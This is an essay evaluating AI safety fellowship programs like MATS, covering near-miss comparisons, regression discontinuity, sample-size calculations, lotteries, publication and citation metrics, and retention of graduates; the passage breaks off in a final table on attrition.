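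The British study's results on research output match those of the Dutch one. Award winners raised significantly more research money afterward than the unsuccessful finalists, but they did not publish more or receive more citations. Women who won were cited more than women who did not, but there was no such difference among men. Stavropoulou and Viney think that extra mentoring for women and generous maternity policies may partly explain this. The difference could also be due to chance, since they looked at several outcomes in two smaller groups.

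These results are another reason to think that MATS fellows might have published as much without the program. But citations are a crude measure of quality, and ten weeks with a mentor may make more difference to someone who has never done research than a grant makes to someone who already has an academic post.

### A misleading benefit of rejection

*Early-career setback and future career impact* found that applicants who narrowly missed an NIH grant later outperformed those who narrowly won one, despite receiving an average of $0.29 million less from the NIH over the next five years. This suggests that early failure can improve researchers' later performance.

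The replication found a simpler explanation for the apparent benefit of rejection. The original analysis followed only people who applied again. Winners did so whether or not their research was going well, but unsuccessful applicants may have been more likely to do so if it was, which would have left the less successful ones out of the comparison. When the replication counted everyone who had been near the cutoff, the papers that winners and losers published after the first application had about the same citation impact. One of its reviewers noted that the apparent benefit seemed to come from only one of the six funders.

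An AI safety program would repeat this error if it compared its fellows only with the rejected applicants who are now easy to find in the field. Those applicants succeeded anyway, so the comparison would make the program look useless even if it had helped its fellows a lot. The evaluator has to look for everyone who applied, including people who have gone back to their old careers.

### What applies to a fellowship

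Selection biases simple comparisons in the opposite direction for fellowships. Supported work took people with much worse prospects than the average worker, so a simple comparison with outsiders made the program look harmful. MATS takes the strongest applicants, so a simple comparison with the people it rejects would make it look more effective than it is. The grant data show how large this bias can be, but not how much of a fellowship's results it explains, because fellowships use different criteria and the people they reject have other ways into the field.

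The effects of rejection probably carry over to AI safety programs. Dutch researchers who narrowly missed a grant were still in academia and could apply again, but a third fewer of them did than narrow winners. A software engineer rejected from a fellowship can go back to a well-paid job, so rejection may discourage her even more. Bol and colleagues suggest that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. MATS has the scores to do this, and its returning applicants do better than first-time ones, so encouraging near-miss applicants to try again looks worthwhile. Doing so would also reduce the measured effect of MATS, because more of the comparison group would end up in the field.

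The time scale is harder to apply to AI safety. Bol and colleagues waited up to 16 years to see who became a professor, and AI safety programs and jobs will be unrecognizable after that long. Two or three years is long enough to see whether people have entered the field and stayed for a while, but not to judge most of their research. A program that wants an answer sooner would do better to trace people who applied in 2023 or 2024 than to start with its newest cohort.

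Small samples are probably the biggest obstacle. The replication had 1,699 applicants near the cutoff, and its effect of about 3 points could still have been chance (p = 0.087). MATS put 63 people on the waitlist for its summer 2026 cohort. If its effect on entering the field is also about 3 points, MATS won't be able to detect it, even with many years of applicants. An effect of 20 or 30 points would be much easier to detect.

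## What would a comparison with rejected applicants show?

A fellowship could estimate how much it changes the careers of the last people it admits by comparing them with the applicants it narrowly rejected. The estimate would reveal little about the strongest fellows, and most programs are too small to get a precise one alone. All 17 programs in the September 2026 audit score applicants and keep their contact details, so each could attempt this comparison.

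### What the audit found

The auditor, Laura Thomas-Walters, is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the 17 programs. She used AI tools to find what each had published about its results, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What she looked for | Programs that had published it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
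| The response rate of the survey behind their outcome claims | 2 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort ran | 0 |
| Caveats about the method alongside the headline figure | 2 |

Four of the 17 entries are Kairos and three programs it runs, so the audit covers 14 organizations, and only what they have made public. Kidd replied that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without sharing the results. The main funder may therefore know more than the audit suggests, but smaller donors and other programs can't learn from those evaluations.

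Thomas-Walters found that the organizations with the most money tended to publish the fewest details. By contrast, AI Safety Camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. According to the audit, it is the only one of the 17 to have commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least flattering estimate. The assessors warned that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety, so those who became much more involved afterward may not have needed it. Kidd says the camp paid for an assessment because it was struggling to raise money, while better-funded programs had little reason to. If he is right, funders could get more assessments by asking for them.

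The audit prompted ML4Good to publish the impact assessment it had used in a funding application. ML4Good was not one of the 17, so its response rate and full cost per outcome don't change the table. It has no comparison group yet but says it will aim to publish one for its next cohort. MATS is also working on an updated impact analysis.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, the method behind the near-miss studies of research grants. It relies on applicants just above and just below an admission cutoff being almost the same, except that the program admitted only one group. An evaluator would work through these steps:

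1. Collect every applicant's score S, the cutoff score c and the admission decision.
2. Choose a range of scores around the cutoff, and find out whether each person in that range holds an AI safety job on a set date (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0).
3. Fit one line to the outcomes of the people below the cutoff and another to the outcomes of the people above it.
4. Measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

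In symbols, the gap is

jump = lim(s→c from above) E[Y | S = s] − lim(s→c from below) E[Y | S = s],

where E[Y | S = s] is the share of people with score s who hold such a job.

Suppose the cutoff is 70 and the evaluator traces everyone who scored between 60 and 80. Among rejected applicants, the share in AI safety jobs climbs steadily from 20% at a score of 60 to 40% just below 70. Among admitted applicants, it climbs from 52% at 70 to 72% at 80. The jump at the cutoff is 52 − 40 = 12 percentage points. If scores are evenly spread, a simple comparison of the two groups would give 62% against 30%, a gap of 32 points. The other 20 points arise because people with higher scores were more likely to have AI safety jobs on both sides of the cutoff.

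A wider range of scores around the cutoff includes more applicants, but the result then depends more on whether straight lines fit the data. Reviewers can also spoil the comparison by raising the score of a favorite who fell just short. An unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff would be a sign of this. The evaluator should also run a placebo test, checking whether applicants on the two sides of the cutoff had similar publications and experience before they applied.

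### Finding the cutoff at MATS

Some programs have no clean cutoff score for admission. MATS's score for the main track of its summer 2026 cohort only decided which applicants reached the mentors. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 of the applicants who reached the mentors into ten groups by score. From the lowest-scoring group to the highest, mentors ranked 19%, 7%, 30%, 2%, 28%, 16%, 26%, 28%, 35% and 38% of applicants as acceptable. The chances rise overall, but there is no score at which rejection turns into admission.

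MATS concludes from these figures that low scorers had almost no chance, and that a minimum score around the 30th to 40th percentile would have excluded nobody with a real chance. Its own table contradicts this, since the lowest four groups contain 33 of the 130 people whom mentors ranked, or about a quarter.

An evaluator could instead use the earlier cutoff, which decided who reached the mentors. But mentors ranked only 13% of the people in the lowest two groups, so getting past that cutoff raised someone's chance of a place by 13 points at most. Even if MATS raised each fellow's chance of an AI safety job by 20 points, the share of applicants with such jobs would jump by under 3 points at this cutoff. MATS also made exceptions to the cutoff. Its *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes applicants sent to mentors despite low scores, including some whom a language model had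 recommended for particular mentors. Mentors ranked about 11% of those.

The mentors' own lists are more useful, because they separate the people who got offers from those on the waitlist. Within each list, an evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked people who got offers with the highest-ranked people who did not. A comparison needs people who applied early enough to have had time to find jobs. For most older cohorts, these lists are the only option, because Summer 2026 was the first round with a fully central review.

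### Declined offers and other fellowships

An evaluator has to count people who decline a place as part of the admitted group. Suppose a fellowship offers places to 50 people near its cutoff, and 30 of them later work in AI safety, including five who declined because a safety organization had already hired them. Leaving those five out reduces the placement rate from 60% to 25 out of 45, or about 56%. If half of the narrowly rejected applicants also found such jobs, the estimated effect would fall from 10 percentage points to about 6. Leaving out people who declined because they had lost interest would instead make the estimate too high.

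With everyone included, the jump measures the effect of an offer. As in the job-training trials, dividing it by the difference in attendance gives the effect of attending. If 80% of people just above the cutoff attend and nobody below it does, a 12-point jump means that attending has an effect of 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 points on those who attend because of the offer. This assumes that an offer has no effect on people who turn it down, which may not be quite true if they mention it to employers. If 30% of the rejected applicants find an equally good fellowship elsewhere, the same jump means that attending any such fellowship has an effect of 12 ÷ (0.8 − 0.3) = 24 points.

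Some rejected applicants also apply again. About a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before, and MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so someone it rejects in spring could be a fellow by autumn. Evaluators should keep such people in the rejected group for the round in which they were rejected, and report how many later got in. The application form asked only whether someone had applied before, but MATS now recommends recording when they applied and what happened.

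### Inconsistent scores

A near-miss comparison can work with noisy scores, but inconsistent scores are harder to deal with. A commenter on the audit who had managed technical hiring described a round that failed because panelists had different ideas of a strong candidate, which didn't show in the final score. If one panel would give a 70 to an applicant another panel would give a 60, a single cutoff will put people in the wrong order.

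The solution is to measure each applicant's distance from the cutoff within their own panel. The commenter also suggested two checks that don't require data on careers. One is to see how far apart the scores were when two panelists graded the same application, and the other is to ask panelists to write down separately what they were looking for.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose half of the near-miss applicants end up in AI safety jobs without the program. To detect an increase from p₀ to p₁, a comparison of two equal groups needs about

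n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

people in each. The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and an 80% chance of finding one that is. For an increase from 50% to 60%, n is 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, or about 385.

A regression discontinuity needs a larger sample than a comparison of group averages because it estimates the two lines at their ends, where they are least certain. If scores are evenly spread, the variance there is four times that of a group average, so the sample has to be four times as large for the same precision.

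| Increase in placement rate | People per group if chance decides who gets in | People on each side of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 6,250 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 | 1,540 |
| 50% to 70% | 90 | 360 |
| 50% to 80% | 36 | 143 |

Most programs are far too small to detect a 10-point increase in a reasonable time, as the next table shows. The table counts everyone admitted, even the strongest participants, who scored far above the cutoff, so programs would need more rounds than it lists.

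| Program | People per round | Rounds to reach 385 | Rounds to reach 1,540 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | 12–16 | 25–33 | 97–129 |
| ARENA | About 30 | 13 | 52 |
| MATS | About 120 | 4 | 13 |
| SPAR, autumn 2025 | 309 | 2 | 5 |

MATS had 63 scholars in winter 2023–24, close to the audit's figure of 60, but its recent cohorts are about twice that size. The number of close rejections also limits what a comparison could detect. With 126 offers and 63 people on the waitlist, even a simple comparison in one round could reliably detect only an increase of about 22 points or more. Three rounds would lower that to about 12. If MATS also included the 330 applicants whom mentors tested or interviewed but did not rank, one round could detect an increase of about 14 points. But these applicants are less like the fellows, so more of any gap in outcomes would be due to selection.

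A study that is too small can mislead readers. Suppose 30 of 50 people just above a cutoff have AI safety jobs, compared with 25 of 50 just below. The estimated effect is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to 29. A careless reader could conclude that the program doesn't work, when the data are also compatible with a large benefit. The evaluator should say in advance how large an effect would matter to a funder, and then publish the whole interval.

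### Pooling the programs

Several programs could reach a useful sample size together. Each would express its applicants' scores as distances from its own cutoff, and an evaluator would estimate the jump for each program and average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × jumpᵢ) ÷ Σwᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 ÷ (standard error of jumpᵢ)².

Weronika Żurek, who reviewed the field's talent needs, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programs in 2026. If a fifth of them were just above a cutoff and as many applicants were just below one, each group would have 400 to 500 people. A simple comparison could then detect an increase of 9 or 10 percentage points, and a regression discontinuity could detect an increase of 18 to 20. A program that claims to change careers could realistically have effects that large, but getting samples of this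 size would require nearly every fellowship to take part.

The pooled figure would be an average, so it could hide one excellent program among several that make no difference. Pooling would also let the evaluator see when a person rejected by one program had joined another. Many people apply to several programs, so the analysis must match repeated names to avoid counting one person as several. Kairos's Talent Commons might supply the shared records, provided it includes rejected applicants. Kidd suggested a database of everyone working in AI safety, which would show how people entered the field but would leave out rejected applicants who gave up.

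### Does it study the right people?

The comparison would measure the program's effect on applicants near the cutoff. A commenter who has worked with ML4Good objected that a bootcamp of 15 runs mainly for its best three participants, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. ML4Good admits the other 12 partly because it can't be sure in advance who the best three will be. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would therefore miss most of what the organizers care about.

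Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so the program may make the biggest difference to applicants near the cutoff. This is a good argument about who enters the field, but a program can also make people better at their work. Suppose all 15 participants would have entered the field anyway, and that without the program the top three would each do 20 units of good over their careers and the other 12 would do 2.5 each. If the program improves everyone's work by a tenth, it adds 9 units, 6 of them from the top three.

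So a near-miss comparison is most useful to a funder deciding whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60, which is how Thomas-Walters describes it. Closing the program would affect every fellow, so that decision needs other evidence about the strongest ones, such as interviews with their employers. Pooling comparisons across programs would help a little by covering a wider range of ability, since someone near MATS's cutoff might be among the best applicants to a less selective program.

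The same commenter pointed out that some cutoffs are not arbitrary. ML4Good may find that 15 of 100 applicants meet its standard and run a bootcamp for 15, though it would have taken 25 if 25 had met it. A regression discontinuity still works in that case, and a constant standard makes it easier to combine data from different rounds.

### Is it worth the time?

Kidd objects mainly to experiments that change whom MATS admits. He expects human-level AI within a few years, so he thinks that every cohort matters and that slightly weaker fellows could do lasting damage by wasting the best mentors' time. Mentors volunteer, and he regards them as MATS's main clients. They decide which fellows to take, and the top mentors want to work only with the best fellows. He also notes that MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and senior hires, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

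None of this is a reason to avoid studying past applicants. As Thomas-Walters replied, a retrospective study doesn't require any mentor to take a fellow they didn't choose. The people who applied in 2024 have already had their 18 months, so the study would match their old scores to their current jobs. Short timelines strengthen the case for doing it now, because a result in 2029 could come too late to affect funding decisions.

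Another commenter argued that programs at this stage work, so they should hire a good manager with a short-term performance target instead of spending money on measuring whether they work. But the obvious short-term target is the placement rate, which a program can raise by admitting people who would have succeeded anyway.

The worry that an outsider could measure the wrong things has more substance. Kidd argues that judging impact requires detailed knowledge of the research, and that people in the field still disagree about which work helps. He first doubted that an independent analysis would beat an internal one, then said that one from a capable team would obviously be better and that he would fund it if he had no conflict of interest. A commenter replied that knowing what is best for AI safety and knowing how to measure impact are different skills. So people in the field can write the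 rule for which jobs count, and an outsider can apply it and run the analysis.

### Measuring speed

Because MATS mainly aims to speed up careers, a study that only measures who is in the field after two years could miss the benefit Kidd cares about. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. Jesse Hoogland of the research nonprofit Timaeus thinks Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about without MATS, but more than a year later.

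Thomas-Walters points out that time to a first job can be observed for both groups, so comparing them could test these claims. The table gives an invented example.

| Months after the decision | Admitted, in an AI safety job | Narrowly rejected, in an AI safety job |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 20% |
| 12 | 60% | 45% |
| 18 | 70% | 65% |
| 24 | 75% | 75% |

No single date gives a fair picture here. A better summary is the area between the two curves:

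months gained per person = Σ (share admitted − share rejected) × length of each period,

using the average gap in each period. Starting from no gap at month 0, the average gaps are 10, 17.5, 10 and 2.5 points over four six-month periods. Together they come to 2.4 months of extra work in the field per admitted person.

The evaluator must also decide whether to count MATS's paid extension as a job. Counting it will, by definition, make MATS look quick to place fellows in jobs, while excluding it may make fellows look slower than rejected applicants who went straight to work. Publishing the results both ways would show how much the comparison depends on that choice.

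### A lottery for the last places

A program could avoid most of these statistical difficulties by using a lottery. It would admit its clear favorites as usual, reject clearly unsuitable applicants, and choose at random among applicants it can barely tell apart. Those admitted and rejected by lottery would be alike on average, so the evaluator wouldn't need to fit lines or use a sample four times as large.

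If MATS filled 30 of its roughly 120 places in each round by lottery from 60 applicants whom mentors considered about equally good, then after three rounds, or one year, it would have 90 admitted and 90 rejected applicants to compare. That is enough to detect an increase in an outcome rate from 50% to 70%. The length of the summer 2026 waitlist suggests that MATS has enough acceptable candidates. Mentors with strong preferences about whom they get could opt out.

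Kidd's objection about mentors still partly holds, since a volunteer may resent losing a preferred candidate in a random draw even if the two candidates were nearly equal. Some commenters thought a lottery would also be unfair to applicants, and one called it "a bit savage". Another replied that rankings among the best applicants are mostly noise, so a lottery with rules published in advance could reduce bias. Programs could give applicants who lost the draw a certificate saying they had been selected for it. This would reduce the harm to their careers, but if employers valued the certificate, the estimate would leave out part of the benefit of admission.

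Randomized trials have been used to evaluate other kinds of training. The World Bank's *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment* includes a randomized trial of a coding bootcamp in Medellín, Colombia, alongside qualitative studies in Beirut and Nairobi. Malengo, which supports Ugandan students in Germany, has early results from a randomized trial that also followed the students' siblings and friends at home. Evaluators in AI safety should also look beyond the participants, because comparing randomly accepted and rejected applicants can't show whether those accepted took jobs that other people in the field would have gotten.

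### Consent and blind coding

Applicants gave their details to get a place, so a program shouldn't simply reuse those details for research. Thomas-Walters suggests either asking past applicants for consent or documenting why the program has a legitimate interest in the study, with names replaced by codes and no results reported for individuals. Asking for consent brings back the problem of nonresponse, since rejected applicants have less reason to reply. A program that asks should therefore report how many agreed in each group. For future rounds, a consent checkbox on the application form would be enough.

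MATS already has some of this infrastructure. For its selection analyses, it replaced names with codes that link each person's records across cohorts. Programs could also use rejection letters to explain the study and say when they will follow up. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026 with two templates, recommends that letters at least point people toward other opportunities and ways to improve. Such letters help applicants but make near-miss applicants more likely to train elsewhere.

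A program that analyzes its own data could also try several definitions of success and publish only the most favorable. Another commenter pointed out that MATS could run the whole study privately and not publish a disappointing result. A program can guard against this by publicly posting a dated plan before anyone looks up the outcomes. The plan should name the cohorts, the range of scores, the jobs that count as success, and when outcomes will be measured, such as 18 months after the decision. It should also explain how the analysis will treat people who can't be found.

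Someone who doesn't know which applicants got in should decide whose job counts as AI safety work. Fellows list the fellowship on LinkedIn, so an assistant would have to copy each person's current role into a separate file and remove any mention of the program. Fellows may also be easier to find, because they may appear on program websites. If the evaluator finds 95% of fellows and 75% of rejected applicants, counting the missing people as working outside the field would make the program look better than it is. The evaluator should use the same search for both groups and report how many people they found in each.

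### The nearest existing studies

No one has yet run this design on an AI safety program, but people in the effective altruism movement have tried to measure the effects of conferences and career advice. For *Case control survey of EAGx attendees*, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed attendees of a regional effective altruism conference in Australia before the 2023 event and six months later, along with a group who did not attend. Like LaLonde's growth comparisons, their estimate was the difference between the two groups' changes. They found no lasting change in behavior. The study has serious limits. The two groups already differed in several ways before the conference, 41% of the attendees dropped out before the second survey, and only a few percent of the people invited to join the comparison group replied. Commenters also suggested that people's involvement usually fades with time, so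 attendees who merely stayed as involved as before might have benefited. But that would require the comparison group's involvement not to have faded in the same way, and one commenter struggled to see why it wouldn't have.

A member of the conference team replied that the survey was probably too small and measured outcomes the events don't mainly aim to change, such as attending more events. The team wants people to find jobs and collaborators, and expects much of the value to come from a few cases. Fellowship organizers could raise the same objections to a study that found no effect, so they should agree with the evaluator beforehand on which outcomes matter. Thomas-Walters also notes that the study could have used the conference's admissions process to form its comparison, but did not.

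Animal Advocacy Careers has done the closest thing to an experiment on career advice. It tested one-hour advising calls, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours, and a nine-week online course that ended with help writing a career plan. It designed both studies as randomized trials and registered its plans in advance. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* reports tentative evidence that both services had positive effects, though difficulties with the method prevent firm conclusions. The trials are a useful model for small organizations, but they are weak evidence about a fellowship in which people do research full-time.

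Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) based its estimate of the course's impact in 2021 on rough inferences from the trial, then switched to interviewing participants who had found jobs. It credited the course with 5 ICAPs, its impact-adjusted measure of placements. The interviews let the organization keep the figure up to date, but they rely on participants' own accounts of the course's effect.

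## Do graduates stay in the field, and how good is their research?

Comparing job placements doesn't show how long graduates stay in the field or how good their research is. MATS has published more than any other program about the research its fellows go on to do. About three quarters of those who started in summer 2024 or early 2025 had a paper by May 2026, but no outside expert seems to have rated the papers without knowing who wrote them. There is even less evidence on retention, since no program seems to have published the share of its graduates still in the field one, two or three years later.

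### How many fellows publish

MATS tracks its fellows' papers and citations, and its 2025 alumni survey also asked about publications. Both sources treat each extension as a separate cohort and list each person only under the latest one they attended, so someone who went on from cohort 6.0 to its extension appears under 6.1. *Where do MATS alumni go?* breaks down the survey results this way. The share of respondents with a publication ranges from 33% to 100%, but four of the nine groups have ten people or fewer. The table combines each extension with the cohort it came from.

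| Cohort and its extension | Fellows in the tracker | With a paper by May 2026 | Survey respondents | With a publication in the third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not covered | Not covered | 10 | 70% |
| 5 | 51 | 65% | 10 | 100% |
| 6 | 75 | 76% | 23 | 74% |
| 7 | 73 | 77% | 30 | 73% |
| 8 | 96 | 59% | 33 | 36% |
| 9 | 87 | 14% | Not covered | Not covered |

The figures at the bottom are low mostly because those cohorts have had less time to publish. When MATS ran the analysis, the ninth cohort had had about six months and the sixth about two years. The eighth cohort's share was 36% in the survey and 59% in the tracker more than half a year later. The survey and the tracker cover different groups of people, but a rise of that size is what one would expect as papers come out.

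The fifth cohort has a lower rate than the sixth and seventh, which its age can't explain because it is the oldest in the tracker. It has only 51 people, so the gap could be due to chance. MATS also counts returning fellows under their later cohort, and these fellows may be among the more productive.

The survey has two further problems, which bias its results in opposite directions. MATS again counted a blank answer as a "no", which can only lower the reported publication rate. In the extension of cohort 8, 6 of 18 respondents (33%) reported a publication. If 6 of the other 12 had skipped the question, the rate among those who answered would be 50%. MATS doesn't report how many people left it blank.

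Successful alumni were also more likely to respond, which raises the rate. All ten respondents from the fifth cohort had published, compared with 65% of that cohort in the tracker, even though the tracker allowed more time to publish. If ten people were drawn at random from a group with a 65% rate, the chance that all of them had published would be about 1%. The survey may also have counted work that the tracker leaves out, such as blog posts.

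In the sixth cohort, 94% of fellows who did the extension had a paper, compared with 62% of those who did not. Some of this difference is surely due to the extra months, since many fellows in the spring 2024 extension said it was the only time they produced anything they could show to others. But MATS chose people for the extension partly on their mentors' endorsements and the quality of their research plans, so it had already picked out those most likely to publish.

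MATS followed up with fellows from that extension about five months after it ended, and around 75% had published their results as a paper, blog post or code. According to the follow-up's summary, 57% of the fellows who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of the group. The main text instead gives 57% as the share of the whole cohort that had published a peer-reviewed paper. Only 18 of the 36 fellows took part in the follow-up, so both figures are rough.

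None of these rates can be used to identify papers that MATS only sped up by some months, because their authors would count as published after two years with or without the program.

### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any paper | The person finished a project | Quality, and work that an employer keeps private |
| Paper at a leading conference | Specialist reviewers found the work new and sound | Whether the work makes AI safer; most policy research |
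| Citations | Other researchers noticed the work | Recent papers, and good work in small subfields |
| Mentor's rating | How someone works from day to day | How they compare with people the mentor has never supervised |
| Grants won | A funder expected good work | Whether the work was good; people who take a salaried job and need no grant |
| Organizations founded | Someone persuaded others to fund and join them | Whether the organization does useful work |

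A paper that four fellows write together can also count four times, because each of them counts as published. Their mentor is often a coauthor and may have supplied the idea, so the paper is weak evidence of what the fellows could do alone.

Acceptance at a leading machine learning conference is the closest thing to an independent rating of the research, because reviewers normally don't see the authors' names. In the 2025 survey, about 35 of 106 respondents (33%) reported having a paper accepted at one. But the reviewers judge a paper's contribution to machine learning, so they could accept a clever method that does nothing for safety, or reject a careful test of a dangerous capability because it contains no new method.

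In the 2025 survey, about 77% of respondents from cohorts 4 to 6 had received funding after MATS, compared with about 25% from cohorts 7 and 8. Some of the earlier grants probably paid for the program itself, because in spring 2024 fellows generally needed outside funding to join the extension. More recent fellows have also had less time to apply. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that funders lost interest.

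MATS reports that 10% of alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. Its advert on the Effective Altruism Forum names six of the startups but leaves out the graduation cutoff and the condition that the startups are still active. It also leaves out the cutoff for job placements. Several alumni can found one startup together, so there could be far fewer startups than founders.

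### A few papers get most of the citations

The Forum advert also reports more than 150 papers, more than 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each.

With 150 papers, the average would be 7,400 ÷ 150 = 49 citations. The 113 papers outside the top 37 have at most 37 citations each, so at least three quarters of the papers are below average. Those 113 papers have at most 113 × 37 = 4,181 citations in total, which leaves at least 3,219 (43%) for the top 37. The real share is probably much higher, because this calculation assumes that every other paper has the maximum of 37 citations.

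Averages for small cohorts are even more fragile. The 25 people in the tracker from the cohort 5 extension averaged 45.9 citations each, or about 1,150 in total, while the median person had one paper. If one of them had written a paper with 800 citations, the other 24 would average about 14.5. Had that person gone to a different program, the two programs could swap places in a ranking even though neither's teaching had changed.

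MATS publishes the median number of papers but only the mean number of citations, so readers can't tell how many citations a typical fellow has. Reporting the median number of citations and the share held by the top tenth of fellows would be more informative. The top tenth is more relevant to a funder who cares mostly about exceptional researchers, but one cohort contains only a handful of such people, so their results are weak evidence about the next cohort.

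### Ratings by people who know the work

Mentors watch fellows work for weeks and can see things that aren't visible in papers. MATS asks them for four ratings: skill in the research area, how well the fellow carries out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to its goals. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tested whether these ratings are separate using principal component analysis, which finds the single combined score that captures the most variation among fellows.

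If the four ratings were unrelated, the best combined score would capture about 25% of the variation. In four cohorts it captured between 60% and 69%. If every pair of ratings had the same correlation r, this share would be

(1 + 3r) ÷ 4,

so r would be between about 0.47 and 0.59. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of someone affects every rating. Good researchers may also really know more about safety and care more about it. Either way, four ratings contain much less than four times the information of one, and all of them come from a person who chose the fellow and may be a coauthor.

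Reviewers grade the research plan that each fellow writes during the program, and these grades are the nearest thing to a second opinion beyond mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared the two in three cohorts and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. The grades' correlations with whether the fellow later published were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04. With 72 to 100 fellows in each cohort, chance alone could easily produce values like these.

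The reviewers may have been judging something different, since MATS says the newest grading scheme includes how much a plan would reduce risk from AI. A good plan can also fail for unforeseeable reasons. Still, the results mean that a program could improve its average grade without improving its mentors' ratings or its publication record, so none of these figures alone can measure research quality.

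Mentors' forecasts may also have been too optimistic. In early 2024, they thought that 23 of 56 fellows (41%) could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI lab within a year if they wanted one, and that 9 could found a safety organization. Among the 18 people in the later follow-up, MATS found one founder and no clear case of someone who had planned to join a lab and done so. This is a reason not to report such forecasts as outcomes. It doesn't prove the mentors wrong, because they were judging what fellows could do and the follow-up missed most of the 56.

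No AI safety program seems to have had its graduates' work rated blind by outside experts. An evaluator could collect 40 papers by graduates and 40 papers from around the same time on similar topics by other people, ideally near-miss applicants, and remove the names. Three experts would read each paper and rate its soundness and its usefulness for safety separately. If each reading took three hours, the total would be 720 hours. Experts would recognize some of the papers and should say when they do. They would also disagree about which work is useful, but funders could use the size of that disagreement to judge how much to trust anyone's rating, including their own.

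### How much leaving matters

Retention after t years, R(t), is the share of the people who entered the field who still work in it t years later. The yearly rate of leaving, or attrition rate, is the share of those in the field at the start of a year who have left by the end. If that rate is always a, then

R(t) = (1 − a)^t.

Suppose 100 graduates take jobs in the field, everyone works at least one full year, and people leave only at the end of a year. The researcher-years that each graduate contributes over five years average

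1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + (1 − a)⁴ = [1 − (1 − a)⁵] ÷ a.

| | 10% leave each year | 25% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| Working in year 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Working in year 2 | 90 | 75 |
| Working in year 3 | 81 | 56 |
| Working in year 4 | 73 | 42 |
| Working in year 5 | 66 | 32 |
| Researcher-years over five years | 410 | 305 |
| Still in the field after five years | 59 | 24 |

For a program that places 100 people, cutting annual attrition from 25% to 10% adds 105 researcher-years over five years, an increase of about a third. A program that placed 75 people and lost 10% of them a year would contribute 307 researcher-years, about the same as one that placed 100 and lost 25% a year. Most programs publish their placement rate and ignore attrition, so a funder could easily choose the program that contributes less. The difference grows with time. If the rates never changed, the average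 career in the field would last 10 years at 10% attrition and 4 years at 25%.

Researcher-years don't measure productivity, and people who are burned out but stay in their jobs still count as retained. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety?*, a participant in a summer residency at Constellation, an office where people from many AI safety organizations work, reports seeing a fair amount of burnout and cites survey data that suggest it is widespread.

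### Who leaves?

The best figures on dropout come from the effective altruism community, which overlaps with AI safety. In *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed six samples. He counted people as dropouts if they had stopped both engaging with the community and pursuing careers it considers high-impact.

People who had been more involved were much less likely to drop out. Of 69 people at a 2014 retreat, about 10 (14%) had dropped out six years later. Only one of the 24 speakers had left, compared with 20% of the other attendees. In a much broader group, about 1,500 people took the community's survey in 2014, but only 885 of those who took it in 2018 had joined by 2014. This suggests a loss of about 40% in four years, though some of the missing people may have just stopped filling out surveys.

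Todd estimated that 10% of the most involved people would drop out or become less involved over five years. He estimated 20% for people as engaged as a typical employee of an effective altruism organization, 30% for enthusiasts with fewer social ties, and 40% for people who had pledged donations but were otherwise little involved. These estimates correspond to yearly rates of about 2%, 4%, 7% and 10%. If AI safety graduates behave like any of these groups, the 25% column in the table is too pessimistic.

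There are reasons to expect AI safety to lose people faster. Someone can change jobs and stay in a community, but has to find and keep a paid job to remain a safety researcher. Todd also warned that the community had never been through a major scandal. Two years later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had funded many of the community's projects, collapsed.

The MATS follow-up from December 2024 shows that people can leave the field without wanting to. Of the 18 fellows, 11 were working on AI safety full-time and 4 were doing some safety-related work. The other 3 had no job five months after the extension ended. MATS called this a partial failure of its support for people leaving the program and blamed, among other things, career plans with no backup. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, which they can continue only while their grants or savings last.

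Few of the people in the data had moved into work that makes AI more capable. One person in the follow-up had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. By Clay's rough count, about 30 of the 647 people in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* were at frontier labs but not on their safety teams. He has not published a breakdown of everyone else who left, so it is unclear how many returned to their old careers, went back to studying or lost their jobs.

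### People nobody could find

Clay thinks his dataset may cover as little as a third of all alumni. If so, the share still in the field could be anywhere from 27% to 93%, rather than 40% to 90%. A commenter suspected that many of the MATS alumni missing from the dataset had left AI, though some might have removed the fellowship from their profiles because they were senior enough to attract unwanted messages.

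Estimates of how many people leave depend heavily on how missing people are counted. According to Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income, found that 1.7% of its members left each year and another 4.7% went silent, meaning it had not heard from them for two years.

| Who counts as having left | Yearly rate | Still members after five years |
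|---|---|---|
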